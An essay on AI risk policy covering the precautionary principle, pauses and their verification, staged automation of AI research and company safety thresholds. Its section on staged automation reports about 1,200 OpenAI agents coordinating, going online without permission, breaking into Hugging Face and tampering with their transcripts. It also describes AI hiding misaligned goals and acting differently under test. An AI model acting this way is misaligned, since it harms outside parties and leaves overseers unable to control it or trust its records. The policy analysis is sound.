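Regulators have faced similar choices about chemicals and pollution for decades, and many have adopted a "precautionary principle". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) shows in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that its wordings vary greatly in strength. Under the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" where damage could be serious or irreversible. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, is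 stronger. It calls for precautions against any activity that threatens to harm health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry it out.

Under the weak form, a government could require AI companies to report how much of their research they have automated without waiting for a reliable estimate of r. Under the strong form, a company might have to prove that full automation is safe before attempting it.

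Sunstein considers the weak form a truism, but a useful one, since nearly a fifth of Americans once agreed that nobody should take costly steps on global warming until they were sure it was a problem. He objects that strong forms lead "in no direction at all". Both action and inaction create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids everything. For example, letting AI companies automate their research might cause people to lose control of AI, but stopping them might delay medical treatments or let a less careful developer take the lead. A strong precautionary principle, applied consistently, would forbid both choices. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, and they focus on dangers that come easily to mind.

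The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports two replies. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, adds that shifting the burden of proof requires firms to research the dangers of what they do. That advantage would be large in AI, where the companies hold most of the relevant data. But much depends on what they would have to prove. A company could show that its monitoring catches most of the faults that testers plant, but not that automated research will never cause harm.

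The historical record gives some support to precaution. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that governments had often imposed no regulation. Where they had, the rules were mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. Delays in responding to real dangers, such as asbestos, did serious and lasting harm. Steel blames a political bias that favors an influential group's quick profits over preventing harms that are uncertain or far away. AI companies and their investors are a good example of such a group. But a record of mild rules that did little damage is better evidence for measure A than for measure B.

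If nobody can estimate p, one approach is the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. This can be absurdly cautious. Given a choice between an option worth 7 or 6 and another worth 15 or 5, someone following the rule would take the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would therefore use the rule only under certain conditions, one of which is that people care little about gains above the minimum it guarantees. That condition is hard to meet here, since someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what automated research could discover.

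Sunstein's suggestion for the weak form is more practical. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify making companies disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. The evidence as of late 2026 includes a probable doubling of the pace at Anthropic and estimates of r both above and below 1. This seems easily strong enough to justify research and disclosure. Whether it justifies controls depends on what they would cost and how well they would work.

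### Paying to keep a choice open

Governments can often wait and learn before deciding, which the simple rule ignores. But waiting is dangerous if the harm is irreversible. A government can repeal a reporting law, but people who have lost control of AI systems more capable than themselves may be unable to regain it. For such cases, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) proposes that regulators who know little about a harm's size or likelihood should buy an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018) describes this as paying a premium to stay flexible while learning more.

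Measure B shows how an option can be worth having. If the probability of the disaster is 10%, adopting the measure now costs 20 and saves only 5 on average. Suppose a government instead spends 1 on monitoring AI companies and drafting the measure, and adopts it only after a warning. Suppose also that a warning comes in 80% of cases where the disaster is approaching and in 5% of cases where it isn't.

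- A warning then comes 12.5% of the time (8% true alarms and 4.5% false ones).
- After a warning, the probability of the disaster is 8/12.5, or 64%, which is above the 40% that measure B needs.
- The average saving is 8% of 50, or 4. The average cost is 12.5% of 20, or 2.5, plus the 1 spent in advance.

The government comes out ahead by 0.5 on average, where adopting the measure at once would have lost it 15.

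The option is worth much less if nobody has prepared the measure. If drafting it after the warning takes so long that it avoids only 2% of the loss, then even at 64% it would save about 13 for a cost of 20. The government should then ignore the warning, and has wasted its money on monitoring. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, because an explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking. They also warn that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover the use of AI inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report, so a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing.

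Monitoring is worth less to a legislator whose initial estimate is 1% instead of 10%, because the same warning raises that estimate to only 14%, which is too low to justify measure B. That legislator should pay for monitoring only if it could give a clearer signal or if a cheaper measure is ready.

Precautions can be irreversible too. A company that has built secure, isolated data centres to satisfy a new law can't recover the money if the danger turns out to be imaginary, which is a reason to wait before requiring them. So irreversibility favours acting early when the harm is permanent and the precaution is easy to undo, and waiting when the reverse is true. When both are permanent, irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to act early or wait.

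### Pascal's mugging

A well-known weakness of multiplying probabilities by losses is that a large enough loss can justify almost anything. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this with a conversation between the philosopher Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the offer is worth 100 days on average, while the money in the wallet is worth one day. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

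Some arguments about AI look similar. If the loss is the entire future of humanity, a person might set L at 10 quadrillion instead of 1,000. Measure B would then be worth taking at a probability of one in 25 trillion, and hardly any evidence could show that the danger was less likely than that. The same reasoning could rule out the measure, because there is a tiny chance that the measure itself would ruin the future. Yudkowsky, who named the problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, noted that the decision would depend overwhelmingly on tiny differences between tiny probabilities.

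Rejecting the multiplication rule doesn't remove the problem. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that it arises for any "reckless" theory, meaning one in which a big enough prize always makes up for a smaller chance of winning it. They call the alternative timidity, which has implausible results of its own.

People can decide what to do about AI without solving this puzzle, because the probabilities in dispute aren't tiny. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which just over half of the respondents put the chance that uncontrolled AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe loss of power, at 10% or more. That is a quadrillion times the chance Pascal gave the mugger. The respondents may be far too worried, as Thorstad would say, but even if 10% is a hundred times too high,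 the probability is still 0.1%, and people ordinarily buy insurance against risks that likely.

The stakes needn't be astronomical either. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that kills 80 million people, about 1% of the world's population, and that a $10 billion programme would prevent 1% of the deaths. It would save 8,000 lives on average, at $1.25 million each. The US Department of Transportation has valued preventing a death at more than $10 million, so by that standard the programme is worth its cost even if future generations aren't counted. Much more suspicion is warranted when a programme is worth its cost only if L includes trillions of future people.

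This reply works better for governments than for individuals. Someone who donates $100 to AI safety research may have only a minute chance of affecting the outcome, even if the danger is quite likely. But the same is true of a single taxpayer's contribution to a flood barrier, and few people consider flood barriers a case of Pascal's mugging.

### Could later AI solve the problems instead?

Acting now may still be a waste if better AI will soon be able to do the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a tempting version of this idea, in which the only thing worth working on beforehand is "alignment", meaning making superintelligence reliably do what people intend. On this view, people could ask an aligned superintelligence to solve their other problems, while a misaligned one would take over and those problems would no longer matter.

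They accept part of this. Chemists who search for new drugs by hand today will achieve little that lasts if AI soon does the work much faster, and nanotechnology will probably arrive late enough for AI to help manage it. But they argue that other problems will arrive before superintelligence can help, or that the chance to deal with them will pass before then.

Their most convincing example is a seizure of power, in which a small group could use AI of intermediate ability to take control of a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence would not help, because the same group would control it. Choosing who holds power also takes years, since political terms and chief executives' tenures usually last that long. AI researchers can still influence companies by refusing to work for them, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

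Early rules can also set precedents. Countries are now working out norms for autonomous weapons, and these could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one has lasted almost 60 years. They based that date mostly on correspondence with senior international officials, so it is less certain than it sounds.

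MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a deal between the United States and China. Before either knows who will develop superintelligence first, both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having everything. They could therefore agree that the winner will share. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign. This explains why both might want a deal early, but not what would make the winner keep to it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard.

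People with superintelligent advisers would still have to understand the advice and agree on what to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the difficulty by imagining the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

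As the window for acting closes, s shrinks. Suppose that measure A avoids 5% of the loss if a government adopts it today but only 1% if it waits three years. The measure's threshold then rises from 2% to 10%. A government that puts the probability of disaster at 3% today should adopt the measure. If it waits three years and new evidence raises its estimate to 8%, the measure will no longer be worth its cost, even though the disaster seems more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this kind of delay to waiting to buy home insurance until smoke is coming under the kitchen door.

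### False alarms, wasted effort and bad rules

They also argue that much of the preparation costs little if no explosion happens. That is plausible for training officials or writing emergency plans, but even cheap precautions have drawbacks that are easy to overlook.

One is the loss of public trust after a false alarm. If a disaster has a 2% probability, a precaution against it will prove unnecessary 49 times out of 50, even when the government was right to take it. The government knows this beforehand, but voters may remember only that experts predicted a disaster and nothing happened. After two or three false alarms, officials may ignore a true one. A complete estimate of C would include this loss of trust. The risk of losing trust is also a good reason to describe a cheap measure as insurance rather than as a response to a coming catastrophe.

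Money and attention are also limited. Thorstad notes that belief in runaway machine intelligence helped shift philanthropy away from global health and development aid. A donor who funds AI safety gives up what the same money would have done for poor people's health, a benefit that is far better documented. Thorstad also quotes an earlier panel of AI experts that regretted dwelling on "radical long-term outcomes" at the expense of nearer problems. Eric Horvitz, who co-wrote the panel's report in 2012, is now one of the 22 authors warning about an intelligence explosion. His change of emphasis suggests that at least one person who shared the panel's view now finds the scenario less remote, though it doesn't refute the panel's concern.

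Premature rules may do the most damage, because they can make the loss larger. A precedent that lasts for 60 years is valuable only if the rule is good. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow AI research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that merging all advanced AI development into one project might stop rivals from cutting corners on safety, but would also concentrate power in whoever ran the project. If measure A has an 80% chance of avoiding 5% of the loss and a 20% chance of adding 10% to it, it avoids only 2% on average, and its threshold rises from 2% to 5%. If the chance of backfiring is one in three, the measure does no good on average and isn't worth taking at any probability.

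One way to limit this danger is to write rules that take effect only after a specific event. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on an event that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half of the work of machine-learning researchers. Companies would bear little of the cost before then, and legislators would have time to correct mistakes in the rule. The trigger has to be measurable, though. A rule set at "half of the work" would already apply to Anthropic if regulators counted approved code, but in August 2026 it would not have applied if they counted research that Claude completed with only high-level supervision.

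## Would delaying or pausing AI development help?

A trigger is useful only if governments have decided how to respond to it. The most drastic proposal is to stop building more capable AI, at least for a while. Its supporters disagree about who should stop, when, and what would have to happen before they resumed.

### From six months to several decades

The best-known proposal for a pause is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose it if the main developers did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading company stopped, and in July 2023 Musk announced a new AI company, xAI.

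The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, sets conditions rather than a time limit. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that development will be done "safely and controllably". The ban would not cover less capable AI. The statement doesn't explain how to measure scientific agreement or public support.

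Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a much wider ban. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they urge an indefinite treaty against advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They suggest that nobody be allowed more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A full draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and could last for decades. It concedes that verification might leak sensitive information and that the restrictions would be expensive for industry and financial markets.

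In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or temporarily pause AI development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. They would also have to agree on what would start and end the pause and who would judge disputes. Nobody has built the systems this requires, so the statement doesn't yet oblige Anthropic to do anything.

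Anthropic could stop alone at any time, but it thinks this would mostly change which company was in front. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reports that in February 2026 the company dropped its central promise never to train an AI system unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is more favourable to a company using up its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no regulator, and it can't become permanent because it ends when a rival catches up. But today's leads are only a few months long.

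The most detailed plan for delaying AI is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and four co-authors. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. As *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains, both countries first declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops new training runs while they negotiate. Training then resumes under joint rules, and companies publish their algorithms. According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the governments halt again in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts, and use that AI to work on alignment before going further.

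Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, he said in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He defends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### What would the extra time be for?

Safety researchers would use a delay to look for faults that ordinary testing can miss. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that an AI system with the wrong goals might realise this and hide it until it no longer needed to, so developers couldn't rely on fixing each fault as it appeared. He expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart training with a different design. He thinks these interruptions would add up to much more than three months, and probably more than a year.

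Legislators and courts need time as well. Chan and colleagues note that legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish. AI might speed up safety research along with other work, but Anthropic points out that it can't make elections happen sooner than a constitution allows.

If AI took decades to get from human level to superintelligence, governments could wait for signs of trouble before responding. In the default forecast of *AI 2040*, AI goes from outperforming the top experts to being superintelligent in only two months. If negotiators began a treaty at the start of those two months and took a year to agree on it, they would finish ten months too late. Chan and colleagues warn that the window for action may close once an explosion begins. A fast explosion is a stronger reason to have a pause ready than to start one today, because a government that has prepared can still wait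 for a warning.

### What delay costs people who are alive now

The most common moral objection to delay is that it postpones cures. Bostrom gives the fullest version, counting only the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. People now have about 40 years left to live on average. Superintelligence might develop medicine that kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%. If people could expect only 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

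Waiting gives researchers time to lower the risk, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay in years is

t = (1/d) × ln[p₀(m₀ + d) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe from launching today and d is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. A risk that shrinks by 10% a year has a d of about 0.105. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, by which time it has fallen to about 19%.

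The table gives more results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

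Long delays are best when the risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short delay is enough to get most of the work done.

Some of these results change completely under other reasonable assumptions. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately, and if extra years of life matter less to people who already have many, it is to wait 4.4 years.

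The death rate matters even more. A constant rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die every year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. Most people die late in life, so a short delay would mean far fewer deaths than the model implies. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the table gives a delay of eight months. With the actual death rate, the same formula gives about 11 years, though the true answer would be somewhat lower because today's population is ageing. Assuming a life expectancy of 60 years after the launch, instead of 1,400, also lengthens the eight-month delay to about 11 years. Bostrom's conclusion that delays should usually be modest therefore depends heavily on these two assumptions.

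In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to the whole approach because it leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct, and assumes that people want to maximise their own healthy years. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom doesn't discuss. Bostrom acknowledges that he excludes future people, and notes that a 2003 paper of his found that very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

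Bostrom argues that a pause would help more once developers have the actual system to study, because he expects safety research to speed up then. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, then 25% a year for one year, and then 5% a year. If the risk starts at 20%, a pause of 1.3 years cuts it to about 10.5%, and another five years cut it only to 8%. If the risk fell by only 5% a year before the system existed, a 1.3-year pause at that stage would cut it from 20% to 18.7%. A person can reject these numbers and still accept his point about when to pause.

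The rates are guesses, and the opportunity for a late pause is easier to miss. On these figures, a late pause removes 9.5 percentage points of risk and an early pause removes 1.3, so the late pause is better on average if the chance of achieving it is above about 14%. That chance could easily be lower in a two-month intelligence explosion with no agreement in place.

The length of a pause can also depend on what researchers find. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, the average delay in one scenario falls from 6.3 years to 4.2, because systems that pass can launch sooner. In another scenario, the average delay rises from 1.3 years to 3.2, and the average risk at launch falls from 20% to 17%.

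A pause on new systems also wouldn't take away the ones that already exist. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stopped improving today, its effects over 20 years would be as large as the internet's. If he is right, a delay would do less harm, though this wouldn't help patients whose illnesses only a more capable system could cure.

### How could rivals check on each other?

The most common practical objection is that competitors would continue development in secret. An agreement would therefore have to let each side verify where the other's chips are, what they are used for, and whether anyone is working on banned methods.

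Finding the chips is the easiest part. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and few factories make them. Most of the chips are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records can help trace the rest. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The project calculates that if China hid the other 1.5%, a secret programme would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every cheat, as long as the agreement achieves its purpose before a secret programme can succeed.

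Knowing where the chips are is not enough to prevent a software-driven explosion, because a data centre running a million AI researchers would look much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Plan A begins by allowing data centres to run existing models but not train new ones, a rule that is simpler to check. Alexander says the monitoring devices would take one or two years to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost at under $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

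Research into algorithms is the hardest to police, because it can consist of people talking at a whiteboard. The draft treaty relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. This has some chance of working because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Policing would become much harder once AI systems had those skills too.

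Anthropic is less optimistic about verification than Kokotajlo's team. It thinks training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and notes that earlier arms-control systems took decades to build. Both views can be right, since inspectors can find a large building without knowing what its computers are calculating. On present evidence, governments could probably count most chips soon and might be able to monitor their use within a few years, but they would have no comparable way to verify a ban on ideas.

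Even with perfect monitoring, the United States and China would still have to agree on terms. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions the United States is least likely to make. But China would see a deal that protected the American lead as containment. Alexander replies that both governments fear losing control of AI, and that China would gain from an enforced tie because it is behind. His reply better explains why China would want a deal than why the United States would.

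The procedure for deciding what to prohibit is also vague. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes an arrangement in which the parties would see all of each other's AI research, and if one of them disliked something, they would discuss it and perhaps agree on a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is only half a deal, because it has no decision procedures. If the United States wanted to raise the limit on capability and China did not, inspectors could tell both governments what was happening in every data centre, but that would not bring them closer to agreement.

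Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If so, a national slowdown would help China less than opponents fear, but the argument would fail if Chinese companies took the lead.

### Hardware that piles up during a pause

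A pause in training doesn't stop factories from making chips. At the rates Genewein and colleagues estimate, the hardware available for AI grows almost fourfold a year. It would nearly double during a six-month pause and grow fourteenfold during a two-year one. If the agreement to pause then broke down, companies would resume training with far more computing power than before the pause.

The danger is greatest for a plan that lasts a decade. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares Plan A to halting a fire outside a city while filling the city with flammable buildings, and considers an intelligence explosion ten times as fast as the one the plan prevented. It adds that algorithms are a problem as well as hardware, because companies would publish new ones that the governments then banned, and a defector could use them all almost at once. More companies and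 countries would also have enough chips to try.

This objection should worry people who think a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent an explosion, because a pause that lets chips accumulate removes that shortage.

Kokotajlo's team recognises the problem and proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could quickly seize them. If the deal collapses, each country destroys its own machines to keep them from the other. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, co-author Thomas Larsen accepts that building so many data centres is wise only if both verification and this threat are reliable. No government has tried anything like this arrangement. It also would not stop the spread of the banned algorithms, which nobody can destroy once they are public.

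Limiting chip production as well would leave less hardware to accumulate, and Yudkowsky and Soares favour restrictions of this kind. The AI Futures Project has some sympathy for a full stop but thinks it would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. Alexander cites as a precedent the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. The choice between the two plans depends mostly on how long a deal would last. If it would last 50 years, there is little reason to build more data centres early, but if it would fail after ten, the parties need to have solved the safety problems by then.

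### Who would enforce it?

A long pause becomes harder to enforce as algorithms improve. If they keep getting three times as efficient each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 400 in five years. Alexander warns that once a university's computers are powerful enough to train a dangerous system, no agreement between countries that distrust each other can work. Delaying that point for long could require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. Algorithms would improve more slowly during a pause, but stopping their progress altogether would mean policing research.

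Bostrom lists several ways enforcement could go wrong. A national ban with an exemption for the military might move AI into secret programmes and make a coup easier. An international ban without exemptions would avoid this, but might lead to a global system of control, or become permanent because there would be nowhere left to continue the work. He also fears that a pause that comes too early will look pointless, and that people will then refuse a later one when they need it.

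Plan A tries to limit these powers by leaving each country to regulate its own companies, while the others verify what they do. Publishing research would also help outsiders see what values companies train into their AI systems. Kokotajlo adds that an unrestricted race also risks dictatorship, since a president or chief executive could end up commanding an army of superintelligent systems. Inspectors who can switch off a data centre have a dangerous amount of power, but probably less than whoever controls the first superintelligence.

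A short pause that the main powers agree on for a specific purpose seems easiest to defend against all these objections. Bostrom describes one in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle. Few chips would accumulate in a few months, and the inspectors would not need permanent powers. But Kokotajlo argues that a few months might not be long enough to make superintelligence safe.

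### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No government had agreed to pause. In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

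The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks mentioned such an agreement. None of the reported terms would limit how capable AI may become or let either country inspect the other's data centres.

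## Could AI research be automated in stages, with limits and checks?

Developers could also keep automating AI research but take each further step only after showing that their safeguards are good enough for it. A company whose AI systems do a quarter of its research would have to present evidence that its safeguards are good enough before letting them do half. If the evidence fell short, the company would wait, improve its safeguards and try again.

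The idea has some support inside the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Ord's list of possible restrictions includes monthly limits on capability growth and enforced pauses at set levels. Ord also argues that small steps let society learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do, a chance it could lose if faster AI research makes each new model a bigger jump.

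### One stage, from measurement to decision

Suppose a company's AI systems complete 25% of its research with only high-level supervision, about the figure Anthropic reported for August 2026, and the company wants to raise this to 50%. It first measures how much of the work AI does, how fast its models are improving, and how much of the AI's output anyone checks. Testers then tell an AI system to sabotage experiments or hide flaws in code, and count how many attempts the company's monitoring catches. An outside auditor reviews the results. Finally, someone with the power to refuse, such as a regulator or the company's board, allows the full increase, a smaller one or none.

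Monitoring that is good enough for one stage can be too weak for the next. Suppose the AI systems take a million actions a day, and one in 100,000 would do serious damage if nobody stopped it. That makes ten dangerous actions a day, and monitoring that catches 95% of them misses one every two days on average. If further automation raises the number of actions tenfold, the same monitoring misses five a day. It would have to catch 99.5% to get back to one miss every two days.

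A higher standard also takes more testing. If the monitoring catches all 60 planted attempts, the testers can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of attempts like these. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 0.5%, they need about 600 attempts without a miss.

Even a perfect score may not carry over to real work, because the planted attempts include only tricks that the testers thought of, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. AI systems can also interfere with the evidence. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions.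 A company that relied on such transcripts could approve the next stage based on false records.

The decision itself can fail if nobody has said beforehand which results mean "no". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes this criticism of the automation figures Anthropic publishes, because Anthropic hasn't said what levels would trigger limits. The figures also don't measure whether staff still understand the research, and human approval of the decision is a weak check if staff don't.

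### What the companies' thresholds trigger

The safety policies of three leading developers include thresholds for automated AI research. The table gives the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

| Company and version | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further | Stronger security, logs of all critical development work, tests of the models' goals and behaviour, published risk reports with outside review |
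| OpenAI, April 2025: "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | No release until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks |
| OpenAI, April 2025: "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI plans no release |
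| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI at about the same cost | A safety review before release and before large-scale use inside the company |

Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years' worth of progress in one year. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the pace, the gain in a year would be 81-fold.

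None of these thresholds automatically stops the work. Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. In the first, it has a model beyond the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and it will wait until its own safeguards are as good. Neither situation seems likely, because rivals are only a few months apart and reluctant to share their evidence. Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy contained a stricter promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026.

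OpenAI's Critical threshold looks stricter, since it applies even to models the company never releases. But *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework doesn't define which safeguards would be enough. The post also says that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement, so only OpenAI judged whether the model had reached the self-improvement threshold.

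OpenAI has already had to interpret the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. After the Hugging Face incident, Fortune (2026) reported that experts disagreed about whether the model had crossed it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if it hadn't, OpenAI should explain how the threshold worked. Another expert suggested that a model might have to find a more severe kind of vulnerability first. After testing a later model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. This was more cautious than waiting for proof, but OpenAI had to make a judgement that the threshold's wording had not settled.

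In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but no separate tier for automated research. The older framework remains the basis of OpenAI's approach.

### How Anthropic's threshold moved in 2026

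At the start of 2026, Anthropic's policy had a lower threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, and the current version has no threshold for entry-level work.

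The new threshold was for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in what AI can do, not in researchers' productivity. In July, it excluded cases in which the overall pace of progress is steady or falling, even if that pace would be much slower without AI. Anthropic explained that the threshold should catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady pace might stay steady.

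That is a sensible way to detect an explosion, but it can miss a loss of oversight. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its earlier pace without AI, and AI tools restored it. AI would then have doubled the pace people could manage alone, and the company would depend on it heavily, yet the company would not have crossed this part of the threshold.

In its report on the Claude Mythos 5.2 model, dated 9 November, Anthropic said the model had probably not met the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its share sale, the company said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading. Counting expected progress is useful in a warning system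 because it gives the company time to prepare. The July version of the policy was still in force when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

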